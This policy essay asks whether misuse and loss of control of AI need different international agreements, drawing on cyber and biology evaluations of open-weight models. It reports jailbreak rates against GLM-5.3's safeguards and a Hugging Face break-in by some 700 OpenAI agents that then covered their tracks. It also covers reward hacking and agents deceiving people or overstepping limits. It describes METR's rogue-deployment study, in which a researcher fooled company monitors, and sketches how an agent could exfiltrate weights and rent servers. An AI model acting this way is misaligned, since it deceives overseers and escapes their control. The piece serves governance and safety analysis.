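# Misuse, loss of control and who must join an AI agreement

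## The two risks and the argument for treating them separately

An international agreement on advanced AI would be a set of promises between states about how they, and the companies under their law, train, run and publish the most capable AI models. People who propose one usually have two dangers in mind. Someone may use a capable model to do great harm, or a model acting on its own may escape its developer's control. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), companies in the United States and China develop almost all leading general-purpose models, and those two states have no such agreement. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy report in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two presidents ended a summit in Washington in September 2026 without one, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line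 on AI risk before the leaders met.

Whoever drafts an AI agreement has to decide which states to invite and what to ask of them. Both decisions depend on whether misuse and loss of control arise in the same way. Researchers already tend to treat the two risks separately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has one heading for the safety of openly published models and another for loss of control and the oversight of automated AI development. This division doesn't have to be exact for a research agenda, but if it is wrong, a treaty that relied on it would leave some risks uncovered.

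### Terms

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by people to cause serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological attack. The United Nations panel describes a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) that wrote reliable attacks on the Linux kernel, the core software on most of the world's servers. The model started from publicly known flaws, and its attacks give an ordinary user account full administrative control. Developers have restricted access to models of this kind. If a gang got hold of one and used it to take over a hospital's servers and demand a ransom, that would be misuse.

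Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop or correct it. *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (Khalid, 2026) recounts how, in 2026, nearly 700 agents (AI systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision) belonging to the American developer OpenAI coordinated a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and then covered their tracks. The incident fits the first half of the definition but not clearly the second, because nothing in the account suggests that OpenAI had lost the power to shut its agents down.

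Anyone drafting an agreement has to decide whether "loss of control" should require that control be hard to regain. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) summarises a much broader definition, from a bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025, which would include a system that merely deviates from established rules or operates beyond its intended scope. The Hugging Face break-in was a loss of control under the bill's definition, but only a warning of one under the stricter definition. The strict sense applies here because the irreversible case is the one people want a treaty to prevent.

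Training is the computation that produces a model's weights, the numbers that hold what the model has learned. Serving, also called inference, is running the finished model. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Serving can be much cheaper, since one copy of a finished model may run on modest hardware, but it becomes expensive when a developer runs many copies at once.

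An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone can download, change and run it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary* that publication cannot be undone because copies can circulate indefinitely. Users can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new data, until its safeguards no longer work. Licence terms do not help much. Meta's licence forbade military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and provides access through an app or a programming interface, so it can watch for abuse and cut people off. The United Nations panel rates a developer's ability to limit misuse as "almost none" for open-weight models and "maximum but currently insufficient" for closed ones.

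A party is a state that has joined the agreement, and a non-party is a state that has not. Companies are neither, so a party has to bind its own companies through domestic law, and its promises to other states are only as effective as that law.

### How a risk escapes an agreement

A risk escapes an agreement when the harm occurs even though the agreement is in force. The steps leading to that harm are the risk's channel, and a channel can begin in three places.

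Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines that the NATO members and China agree to limit the computing power anyone may use to train a model, while some much less capable states stay outside the agreement. One of these states then buys enough chips to train at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke recommends that parties be able to withdraw at four months' notice to stay ahead. Roughly seven in ten of the 86 international agreements that Finke uses for comparison have a longer notice period.

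A party may also cheat, for instance by training a forbidden model in secret. How likely this is depends on what the other parties can do about it. Some designers of agreements want the parties to hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any one of them could withhold its key to halt a violator. Finke assumes the more pessimistic case, in which no party can do this and a great power keeps its word mainly to protect its reputation.

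Finally, harm may come from an activity that the agreement does not cover, even if every party complies fully. Developers can keep improving models below the limit on training compute by using better data and algorithms. A ban on publishing weights does not affect internal deployment, a developer's use of its own model before or without release. A rule that counts the chips in a training run may miss distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch and that it is enough to bring Chinese developers within a few months of American ones.

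These starting points can combine. Thieves working from a non-party might copy the weights of a model that a party had trained legally and never meant to publish. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft, though they doubt that data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers. Harm can also occur outside the country where it originates. If a developer in a non-party publishes a dangerous model, people in any country may misuse it, including people in the most conscientious parties.

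### The argument in four premises

The case for treating the two risks separately runs from the resources that each of them takes to the states that must join.

1. A small actor who wants to misuse AI needs only access to a model's weights and a little computing power.
2. An agent capable enough to escape human control needs frontier-scale training, and perhaps large-scale serving too.
3. Few states can host computing on that scale.
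4. So misuse calls for broad participation and rules on release, while loss of control calls for a few states and rules on training and serving.

Each of these could turn out false, and for different reasons.

Premise 1 is strongest for open-weight models, which cost a user only the computing power to run them. It would be false if a serious attack also required laboratory skill, scarce materials or thousands of copies running at once. It could also become false if developers learned to publish models that stay harmless however much a user retrains them. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data can be ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added afterwards, but that attackers can still disable safeguards by retraining on harmful examples. For now, the premise therefore looks sound for any attack where the attacker lacks only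 know-how.

Premise 2 would fail if people could get the same agent more cheaply, by downloading it, stealing it, distilling it, or waiting for better algorithms to lower the cost of training. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that open-weight AI is outside central control by design, so nobody can permanently secure it against misuse or loss of control. A contributor to the online discussion *We have no plan for preventing loss of control in open* adds that safety researchers have given too little thought to operators who skip even basic precautions. The capability lag, the time open-weight models take to match what closed ones can already do, is therefore important. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated it at less than a year. If a similar lag persists and developers keep publishing model weights, premise 2 may be true of the first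 dangerous agent but no longer true of its successors a year later.

Nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous in this way, and what counts as "frontier-scale" keeps changing.

Good figures support premise 3. According to the United Nations panel, in 2025 the United States held 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China held 15% and everyone else held 10%. The panel also counts 59 notable new models from American institutions that year, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from the rest of the world. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) projects that only the richest companies and states will be able to afford frontier training if cost trends continue. The premise would fail if those trends did not continue, or if chips spread to many more countries. It would also fail if secret clusters were large, since the count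 covers only known ones. And a state might not need to host any clusters if its companies could rent computing power abroad.

Premise 4 can fail even if the other three hold. It infers how many states must promise not to release a model from how many people could misuse one, but the two numbers are different. Almost anybody can download a published model, but publishing one requires having trained or stolen it, and at present few groups could do either with the most capable models. If those groups are all in the few countries that could host a runaway agent, rules on release may need no more parties than rules on training. There are some signs that those countries could agree. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) notes that China's internet regulator has urged developers of open models to assess security flaws more carefully, and that an American government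 centre has been testing open models, including DeepSeek's, for unsafe behaviour. However, an agreement among a few states would not be enough to prevent loss of control if a trained agent could copy itself to rented chips in a country that had not joined.

### Intent and resources

The two risks are defined by who intends the harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, makes this distinction, treating the user as the adversary in misuse and the AI as the adversary in misalignment, where a system knowingly does what its developer did not intend. The channels are distinguished by the resources the harm requires, so the two divisions need not coincide, and it is easy to think of cases in which they do not.

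| | Little computing power | Frontier-scale computing power |
|---|---|---|
| **Misuse** | A gang turns a downloaded model on a hospital | A government trains a model in secret for attack or repression |
| **Loss of control** | A hobbyist runs a downloaded agent without safeguards and cannot stop its copies | A developer's internal agents evade its oversight |

The argument for separation fits the gang and the developer, but it helps little with the secret government model, which is what Amodei fears most. Rules on release would not affect such a model, because nobody would release it. The hobbyist presents the opposite problem, a loss of control that would begin far from any large data centre, so an agreement that monitored only those centres would miss it. Whether today's open-weight agents could cause such a loss of control is a separate question from whether an agreement should plan for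 it.

Someone might deliberately build or instruct a system to undermine human control. Bengio and colleagues mention possible motives including malice, a belief that people should have less control over AI, and emotional attachment to a particular system. Such a case would start as misuse and become loss of control once even the instigator could not stop the system.

Published proposals differ on how to handle the two risks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) come closest to treating them separately in *Superintelligence Strategy*, though they propose a strategy rather than a treaty. Under it, the great powers deter one another's most dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage, while all states have an interest in keeping chips and weights from terrorists. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues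 (2025) call for one global halt to prevent loss of control, and they expect the halt to reduce misuse as well. Amodei calls for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, and thinks the requirement would have to be global to work.

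## Tracing misuse: from one published model to many users

Under the first premise, a small actor needs only a model's weights and a little computing power. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai (also called Zhipu), is a good example because reporters covered its delay and its publication in August 2026, and several organisations have since tested what users can make it do.

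### Training and publication

The developer has the most control while it is training the model. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, though this works better for some abilities than for others. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai said the model's skill at cyberattack emerged during post-training, the late stage in which developers train a general model on particular kinds of task. An ability that grows out of good programming is hard to remove without making the model worse at programming, which is what customers pay for. The developer's government can also restrict the training run or the supply of chips at this stage, though this would hold back an industry it probably wants to grow.

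Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, and then released them under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and pass on a copy. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which make organisations register before using the models that are best at attacking software. Withholding the weights permanently would have hurt Z.ai much more than the two-week delay, since a developer without a large cloud business wins users through free downloads. A government could also require tests before release, but the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models reportedly does not cover open-source ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

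Publication is the last point at which a single organisation, by a single decision, can keep the model out of everyone's hands.

### Copies and safeguards

Once a model's weights are published, nobody can recall them. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" in its July 2026 study *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A website that hosts the files could easily delete them, but copies already downloaded would remain. A state could block downloads within its borders, but this would inconvenience its own researchers and would not affect copies abroad.

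Publishing a model is irreversible, and how much that matters depends on the kind of attack. A published model does not get better at finding software flaws by itself, so defenders with stronger models can in principle find and fix the flaws it would find, which makes that model less dangerous over the years. Nobody can patch the human body in the same way, so a model that could really help someone make a pathogen would stay dangerous for much longer.

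The safeguards that come with a published model can be weak even before anyone tampers with them. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but government testers have reached similar conclusions about other Chinese models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the safeguards of GLM-5.2, the previous version, allowed help with developing cyberattacks. The same assessment found that GLM-5.2 might resist manipulation through prompts better than other Chinese open-weight models. That resistance gives some protection when a company runs the model as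 a service, but people running their own copy can circumvent the safeguards regardless.

Any lasting protection would have to be in the weights before publication, and developers cannot yet provide it.

### Running the model

A small actor can run the model on its own machines, on rented ones, or through a company that hosts open-weight models for paying customers. The model's size affects which of these is practical. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). At one byte each, they fill 320 gigabytes, so the model fits on one server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would need 18 of these chips even if compressed to half a byte each. Few hobbyists own that much hardware, but many firms rent it out.

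Those firms are therefore the next who could intervene, by checking who their customers are and looking for signs of an attack in progress. This would cost them money and reduce their customers' privacy, and an attacker could move to a firm that does not make these checks. Developers have some control over hosting companies through their licences. TechInformed reports that Moonshot requires some businesses that sell access to Kimi K3 to sign a separate agreement with it. The requirement does not apply to internal use.

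After that, only the intended victim is left, with whatever defences it has.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

What an attacker can do with a downloaded copy depends on how capable open-weight models are, and testers have measured that capability best for cyberattacks. In its July study, UK AISI compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with older closed models and measured the lag as the time between their release dates.

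The first test consisted of 70 narrow tasks in areas such as exploiting software flaws, reverse engineering and cryptography. Eighteen suited people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, eight normally called for more than ten years' experience, and the other 44 lay in between. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

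The second test used simulated networks that a model had to attack from start to finish without help. UK AISI gives the most detail on one called "The Last Ones", in which the model starts with a foothold in a company's network and must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines. UK AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released a little under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier of cyber ability even when it was released.

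UK AISI estimates the lag at 4 to 7 months on this evidence, compared with 6 to 10 months for the open-weight models it tested internally from January to September 2025. It considers the network results weaker evidence than the task results, because it has fewer networks than tasks and cannot tell whether a model stalled for lack of hacking skill or lost track of a long task. The simulated networks also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which makes them easier to attack than many real ones. However, UK AISI did not tune the open-weight models for the tests, as a determined attacker might, so it has probably underestimated them slightly. It also warns against assuming that open-weight models will repeat the large jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

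Kimi K3 was an early test of that warning. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times. The institutes also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser and asked for exploits (working attacks). The best American models achieved the most serious result, the ability to run any code, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did not achieve it on any.

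These results are preliminary, and the institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the public would get less out of those models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that if Moonshot distilled an American model, that model's filters would have kept most of its hacking knowledge out of the copy, which would partly explain the gap.

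The gap in exploits narrowed within weeks. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on the same benchmark of Chrome flaws, against 32% for Kimi K3 and 78% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On a separate test of finding flaws, it matched the best closed models. These are a developer's figures for its own product, but in September CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyberattack, as Fasano and colleagues note. The security company Irregular saw it carry out multi-stage attacks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model violated its instructions in separate evaluations, which is a reason to be careful with any score that nobody has checked for cheating.

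The newest estimate of the cyber lag comes from the research group Epoch AI. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 is level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) still gave that figure in *The Epoch Brief* in late October. Barry's index combines different tests from UK AISI's, so comparing the two estimates does not show that the lag has started to grow again.

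For general ability the lag is shorter. Epoch AI put it at four months on average in the first part of 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, and it grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. Raschka also notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

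After a closed model first shows dangerous hacking skills, governments and software companies have had roughly half a year before anyone could download a similarly skilled model. People designing an agreement can treat this lag as a warning period. Anthropic tried to use it by giving Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with it, according to Fasano and colleagues. About five months after Anthropic announced the model, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 had comparable strengths.

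### What $1,000 buys

UK AISI also calculated the cost of its attacks on the simulated network. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Actual costs may differ, because UK AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers. An attacker with $1,000 could buy the following number of complete runs with each model.

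| Model | Price per run | Runs for $1,000 | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | 840 | 84 billion |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | 21 | 2.1 billion |
| Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $85 | 11 | 1.1 billion |

The 840 cheap runs are less useful than they seem, since a model that always gets stuck at the same step will not get past it on the eight-hundredth try. Repetition helps a model that succeeds occasionally. If a run of Kimi K3 cost the same as one of GLM-5.2 and had an independent one-in-ten chance of completing the attack, 21 runs would give an 89% chance of at least one success. One success in ten attempts is weak evidence for that rate. A real company might also notice the first failure and lock the attacker out, but the attacker could try 21 different companies.

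A sum of this size can already buy a serious attack. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) used GLM-5.3 to produce working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that had been published but had not yet reached users. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes this as a controlled test, so nobody attacked actual users.

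An agreement that controlled large computing clusters would not catch spending like this, because the attacker's budget is several hundred thousand times smaller than the cost of training a leading model. The activity would not stand out in a data centre either. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single hosting company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. At that rate, it would process the 84 billion tokens in the table's first row in about three minutes. An inspector who counted chips or looked for long training runs would see ordinary commercial traffic. To find the attacker, the inspector would have to read what customers were asking the models to do. Even that would not work if the attacker used its own server, because there would be no hosting company to inspect.

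### Help with biological weapons

There is less evidence on biology, and much of it concerns closed models. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes a study in which people without a scientific background wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds differ from probability, so if one in ten people succeeded with the internet alone, about one in three would have succeeded with a model.

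The help measured here is help with writing. UK AISI confirmed in a laboratory that some AI-written instructions work, and found models up to 90% better than human experts at advising people whose experiments had gone wrong. It also found that models struggled to design plasmids (rings of DNA used in genetic engineering) from start to finish. These findings don't establish how often a novice using a model would end up with a dangerous virus, and turning written instructions into a weapon takes a lot of further work.

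In July 2026, CAISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did. This measures the model's willingness to answer, and its answers may still be poor. Given the usual lag, open-weight models may well now be able to give novices the help described in UK AISI's 2025 results, but UK AISI says explicitly that its cyber results do not support inferences about other abilities.

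In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei worries that models could help much more than this. A sufficiently capable one, he fears, could let people quickly turn pandemic viruses into weapons with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to organise. He presents this as a question for testing to answer, and the published measurements do not yet come close to settling it.

### Misuse so far

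Violent extremists use AI, mostly for undramatic purposes. Broekaret and Clarke, who study jihadist groups, list propaganda, chatbots that help to radicalise people who act alone, and some operational planning. They warn against both alarmism and naive optimism. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also predicts that extremists will adopt AI opportunistically as it spreads through everyday software. It expects propaganda and recruitment to be among the most important uses, and the effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Little of this depends on open weights, since hosted chatbots can also write propaganda.

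A mass-casualty attack that depended on AI was still a forecast in October 2026, when the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* made nine falsifiable predictions about how the first one might happen. The paper treats such an attack as credible and examines the mistakes by developers, distributors and governments that could contribute to it. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point has published an account of a benchmark that compares closed and open-weight models on how readily they would help terrorists and how useful that help would be. The first results were poor, which is a reason to expect misuse, but they only show how models answered in a test.

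Most discussion of terrorism and AI focuses on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. A commentary in Breaking Defense (2026) recommends that AI companies give conventional attacks similar weight and hire experts on them. This seems sensible, because conventional attackers face fewer problems with materials and laboratory skill that a model would need to solve.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes "Black October", a rush of disclosures of critical software vulnerabilities that he takes as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. Disclosure also tells defenders about a vulnerability, and Lambert reads reports of overstretched emergency teams as a sign that the system is working. He is cautious about treating a large suspected theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance as evidence, because thefts were already common in that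 industry. None of this shows what share of recent attacks used open-weight models, and investigators will often be unable to tell, because a model that runs on an attacker's own machine leaves no record with its developer.

### Attackers and defenders

People who favour publishing weights argue that defenders gain at least as much as attackers. For example, Z.ai says GLM-5.3 found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that can stop one such attack can stop millions more. A hospital or bank can also run an open-weight model privately, without sending details of its own weaknesses to an outside company.

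A related argument is that these models add less than people fear, because researchers can already find many of the same bugs without the most advanced models, as Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out. This is fair for skilled researchers, but less reassuring about people who could not have found the bugs themselves. The security researchers in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) are concerned about how cheap and accessible the ability has become.

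The dispute is largely about speed. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls Delangue's claim overstated and tells The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week while a hospital cannot. Lee's Firefox test supports this reply. A defender who publishes a fix also shows attackers where the flaw is, and everyone who hasn't installed the update is exposed. Finding more flaws therefore helps only defenders who get updates quickly. Large technology companies can probably manage that, but a hospital with old equipment and a small IT department often can't.

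Helping defenders does not always require publication either. The trusted organisations that received Mythos Preview got their head start from a closed model. That approach leaves out defenders whom the developer does not know or trust, including many in poorer countries, and it makes the world's software security depend on which partners a few companies choose. But because defenders can be helped this way, the benefits to them are not enough on their own to justify releasing the weights of the most capable models.

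The argument is different in biology because the physical barriers are higher and the defences are slower. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and suppliers can refuse to sell to suspicious customers. The need for skill becomes less of a barrier as models get better at advising people whose experiments have failed. The need for materials is a stronger barrier, unless Amodei is right that widely available materials would be enough. If an attack succeeded, defenders with the same model would still have to make, test and distribute a vaccine. The case that openness favours defence is weakest in biology, but there is also little evidence that today's open-weight models would make such an attack possible.

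### Stolen weights and hosted services

Stealing a closed model's weights could lead to the same harm as publishing a model. The thieves would get a current frontier model, with no capability lag and none of the monitoring that runs on the developer's servers. Only the developer and its data centres can prevent the theft, by paying for much better security. Few people could misuse the weights if the thieves kept them private, but posting them online would have the same result as an ordinary release.

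Misuse through a hosted service is easier to start and to stop. UK AISI's trends report says that its testers found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system they examined, though finding them is taking more effort. For some kinds of malicious request, an expert needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as those of another model released six months earlier. The company running the service can also fix a weakness after discovering it. A promise not to publish weights would not affect theft or hosted misuse. Preventing these depends on how well developers guard their models against theft and how closely they watch their customers for misuse.

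## Tracing loss of control: what a highly capable agent needs

Someone who wants to misuse a published model can begin with one rented server. Premise 2 of the argument for separation is that loss of control takes far more computing power, to train the model and perhaps also to run it. Before an agent can escape, a developer has to train the model and put it to work. The agent then has to act against the people responsible for it and keep running when they try to stop it.

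### Training the model once

Training is the expensive step, and it requires many chips to work together on one job, often for months. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A developer that uses 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, with each chip sustaining 400 trillion operations a second (about 40% of its rated maximum), performs roughly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. One server with eight of these chips would need about 3,000 years to do the same work. A small actor therefore can't make up for a small budget by training for longer, and would need a cheaper route, such as theft or distillation.

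How hard an agent would be to contain depends on its skills as well as on computing power. According to the *Progress Report* (2026) from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, agents inside the leading companies in early 2026 could complete software projects that take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary, which an agent would need to escape people who were looking for it. A model can therefore be an excellent programmer and still be easy to catch. Better training methods might remove that weakness in a later model, without a larger training run.

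Training also affects whether an agent will break its instructions. Developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for passing tests. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, sometimes by bypassing safeguards. So a developer can produce agents that work against it without anyone intending to.

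An agent can cause trouble before its training ends, so its developer may have to contain it before deciding whether to use the model at all. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face break-in.

### Running many copies

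Running a finished model takes far fewer chips. A server loads the weights once and can run many agents from them at the same time, although each agent needs its own memory for the text it is working on. Developers rarely disclose the size of closed models, so GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 stand in for them here. The table uses servers with eight H100 chips, the same compression as in the earlier memory figures, and an assumed 10 gigabytes of working memory per agent. An agent that kept more text in view would need more memory.

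| | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for the weights | 320 GB | 1,400 GB |
| Servers needed to hold them | 1 | 3 |
| Memory left for agents | 320 GB | 520 GB |
| Agents on those servers | 32 | 52 |
| Chips for 1,000 agents | 256 | 480 |
| Agents in a data centre with 100,000 chips | 400,000 | about 217,000 |

These are upper limits. Agents on a full server also share its processing capacity, so a developer who wanted them to work quickly would run fewer on each server.

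The cost depends on how much text the agents process. An agent that re-reads 70,000 tokens of notes and instructions once a minute processes about 100 million tokens a day. UK AISI used that many tokens for each of its simulated network attacks, so the cost of one attack is also the cost of running one agent for a day. A thousand continuous agents would cost $85,000 a day at the price of Anthropic's Opus models, $46,000 with GLM-5.2 and $1,190 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Over a year that comes to about $31 million, $17 million and $430,000. Even the highest figure is a fraction of what it costs to train a leading model, and a developer running agents on its own chips would probably pay less than its customers do.

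Whether 1,000 agents could do catastrophic harm depends on the opposition they face. The roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face could have run on 22 to 42 servers, if their model was between GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 in size. But a single attack is much easier than holding out for months against a developer or a government. To hold out, the agents would have to find money, replace servers that defenders shut down and outwit the defenders' own AI. A defender with one large data centre could run several hundred agents for each of theirs.

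Premise 2 is therefore well supported for training but less so for serving. A long struggle for control would probably take computing power on a scale that few could supply unnoticed, but a sudden attack by a very capable group of agents might need much less. If each agent used 100 million tokens, 1,000 agents would add only 0.25% to a day's traffic at Fireworks.

### What agents can reach inside a company

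Internal deployment costs little extra, because the developer already has the chips. It also gives agents access that an outsider would have to steal, including the company's code, credentials and computing clusters. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its staff were heavily using an unreleased model, Model 2, for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). If developers train later models on data from an earlier one, a flaw could pass from one to the next unnoticed.

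In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judges that misaligned models are more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through customers' use.

An agent with this access would still have to do something its operators had not allowed. METR is most concerned about a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start one. It concluded that they plausibly had all three, but only for a small rogue deployment.

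The evidence on motive is mixed. When tasks were hard, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. An agent that cheats to finish a task has no obvious reason to keep running once the task is over.

As for opportunity, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. Unlike current models, the researcher could plan in notes that nobody was monitoring. METR thinks monitors with access to those notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. The models it studied had to write out their reasoning to do anything difficult, so their plans were open to inspection.

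### Continuing to run

Agents that run secretly on their developer's chips don't have to pay for the chips, but the developer can switch them off. METR assessed that agents in early 2026 could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept one running through a high-priority effort to shut it down. Both findings apply to cases where someone at the company already suspects something.

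To get out of the developer's reach, an agent would have to copy its weights to other machines. Sending a file the size of Kimi K3's compressed weights takes about three hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. A company can watch for transfers of that size, and UK AISI's security team discovered its own incident in July because of unusual data leaving its research systems. The agent would then need to rent servers, since no legitimate hosting company would already be offering the stolen model. One to three servers could run a few dozen agents. The agent would have to earn or steal the rent and find a hosting company that did not look closely at its customers. An agent built on a published model would not need to steal the weights.

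Agents could also keep running because people were reluctant to stop them. A company whose agents write much of its code would lose a lot of work in a shutdown, and managers might put it off while they argued over whether the evidence was good enough. The company could still act at first, so this would not yet be loss of control in the strict sense, but the delay would give the agents time to make a later shutdown harder.

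### The view that the problem lies in the laboratories

Many researchers who work on keeping AI under control think loss of control is mainly a problem inside frontier laboratories. The strongest models exist there first, sometimes long before the public can use anything similar. Mills recounts, for example, that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The laboratories also have the computing power to run hundreds of thousands of agents, and they give those agents access to the systems that produce the next generation of models. A hobbyist's agent runs on a weaker model, with far less computing power and no access to those systems.

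People who hold this view can add that the laboratories' lead is also a defence. By the time an equally capable agent is loose elsewhere, the laboratories should have stronger models to help find it and repair the damage. This is plausible if the stronger models are under control. But if the escaped agents were a laboratory's best, nobody would have a stronger model to use against them.

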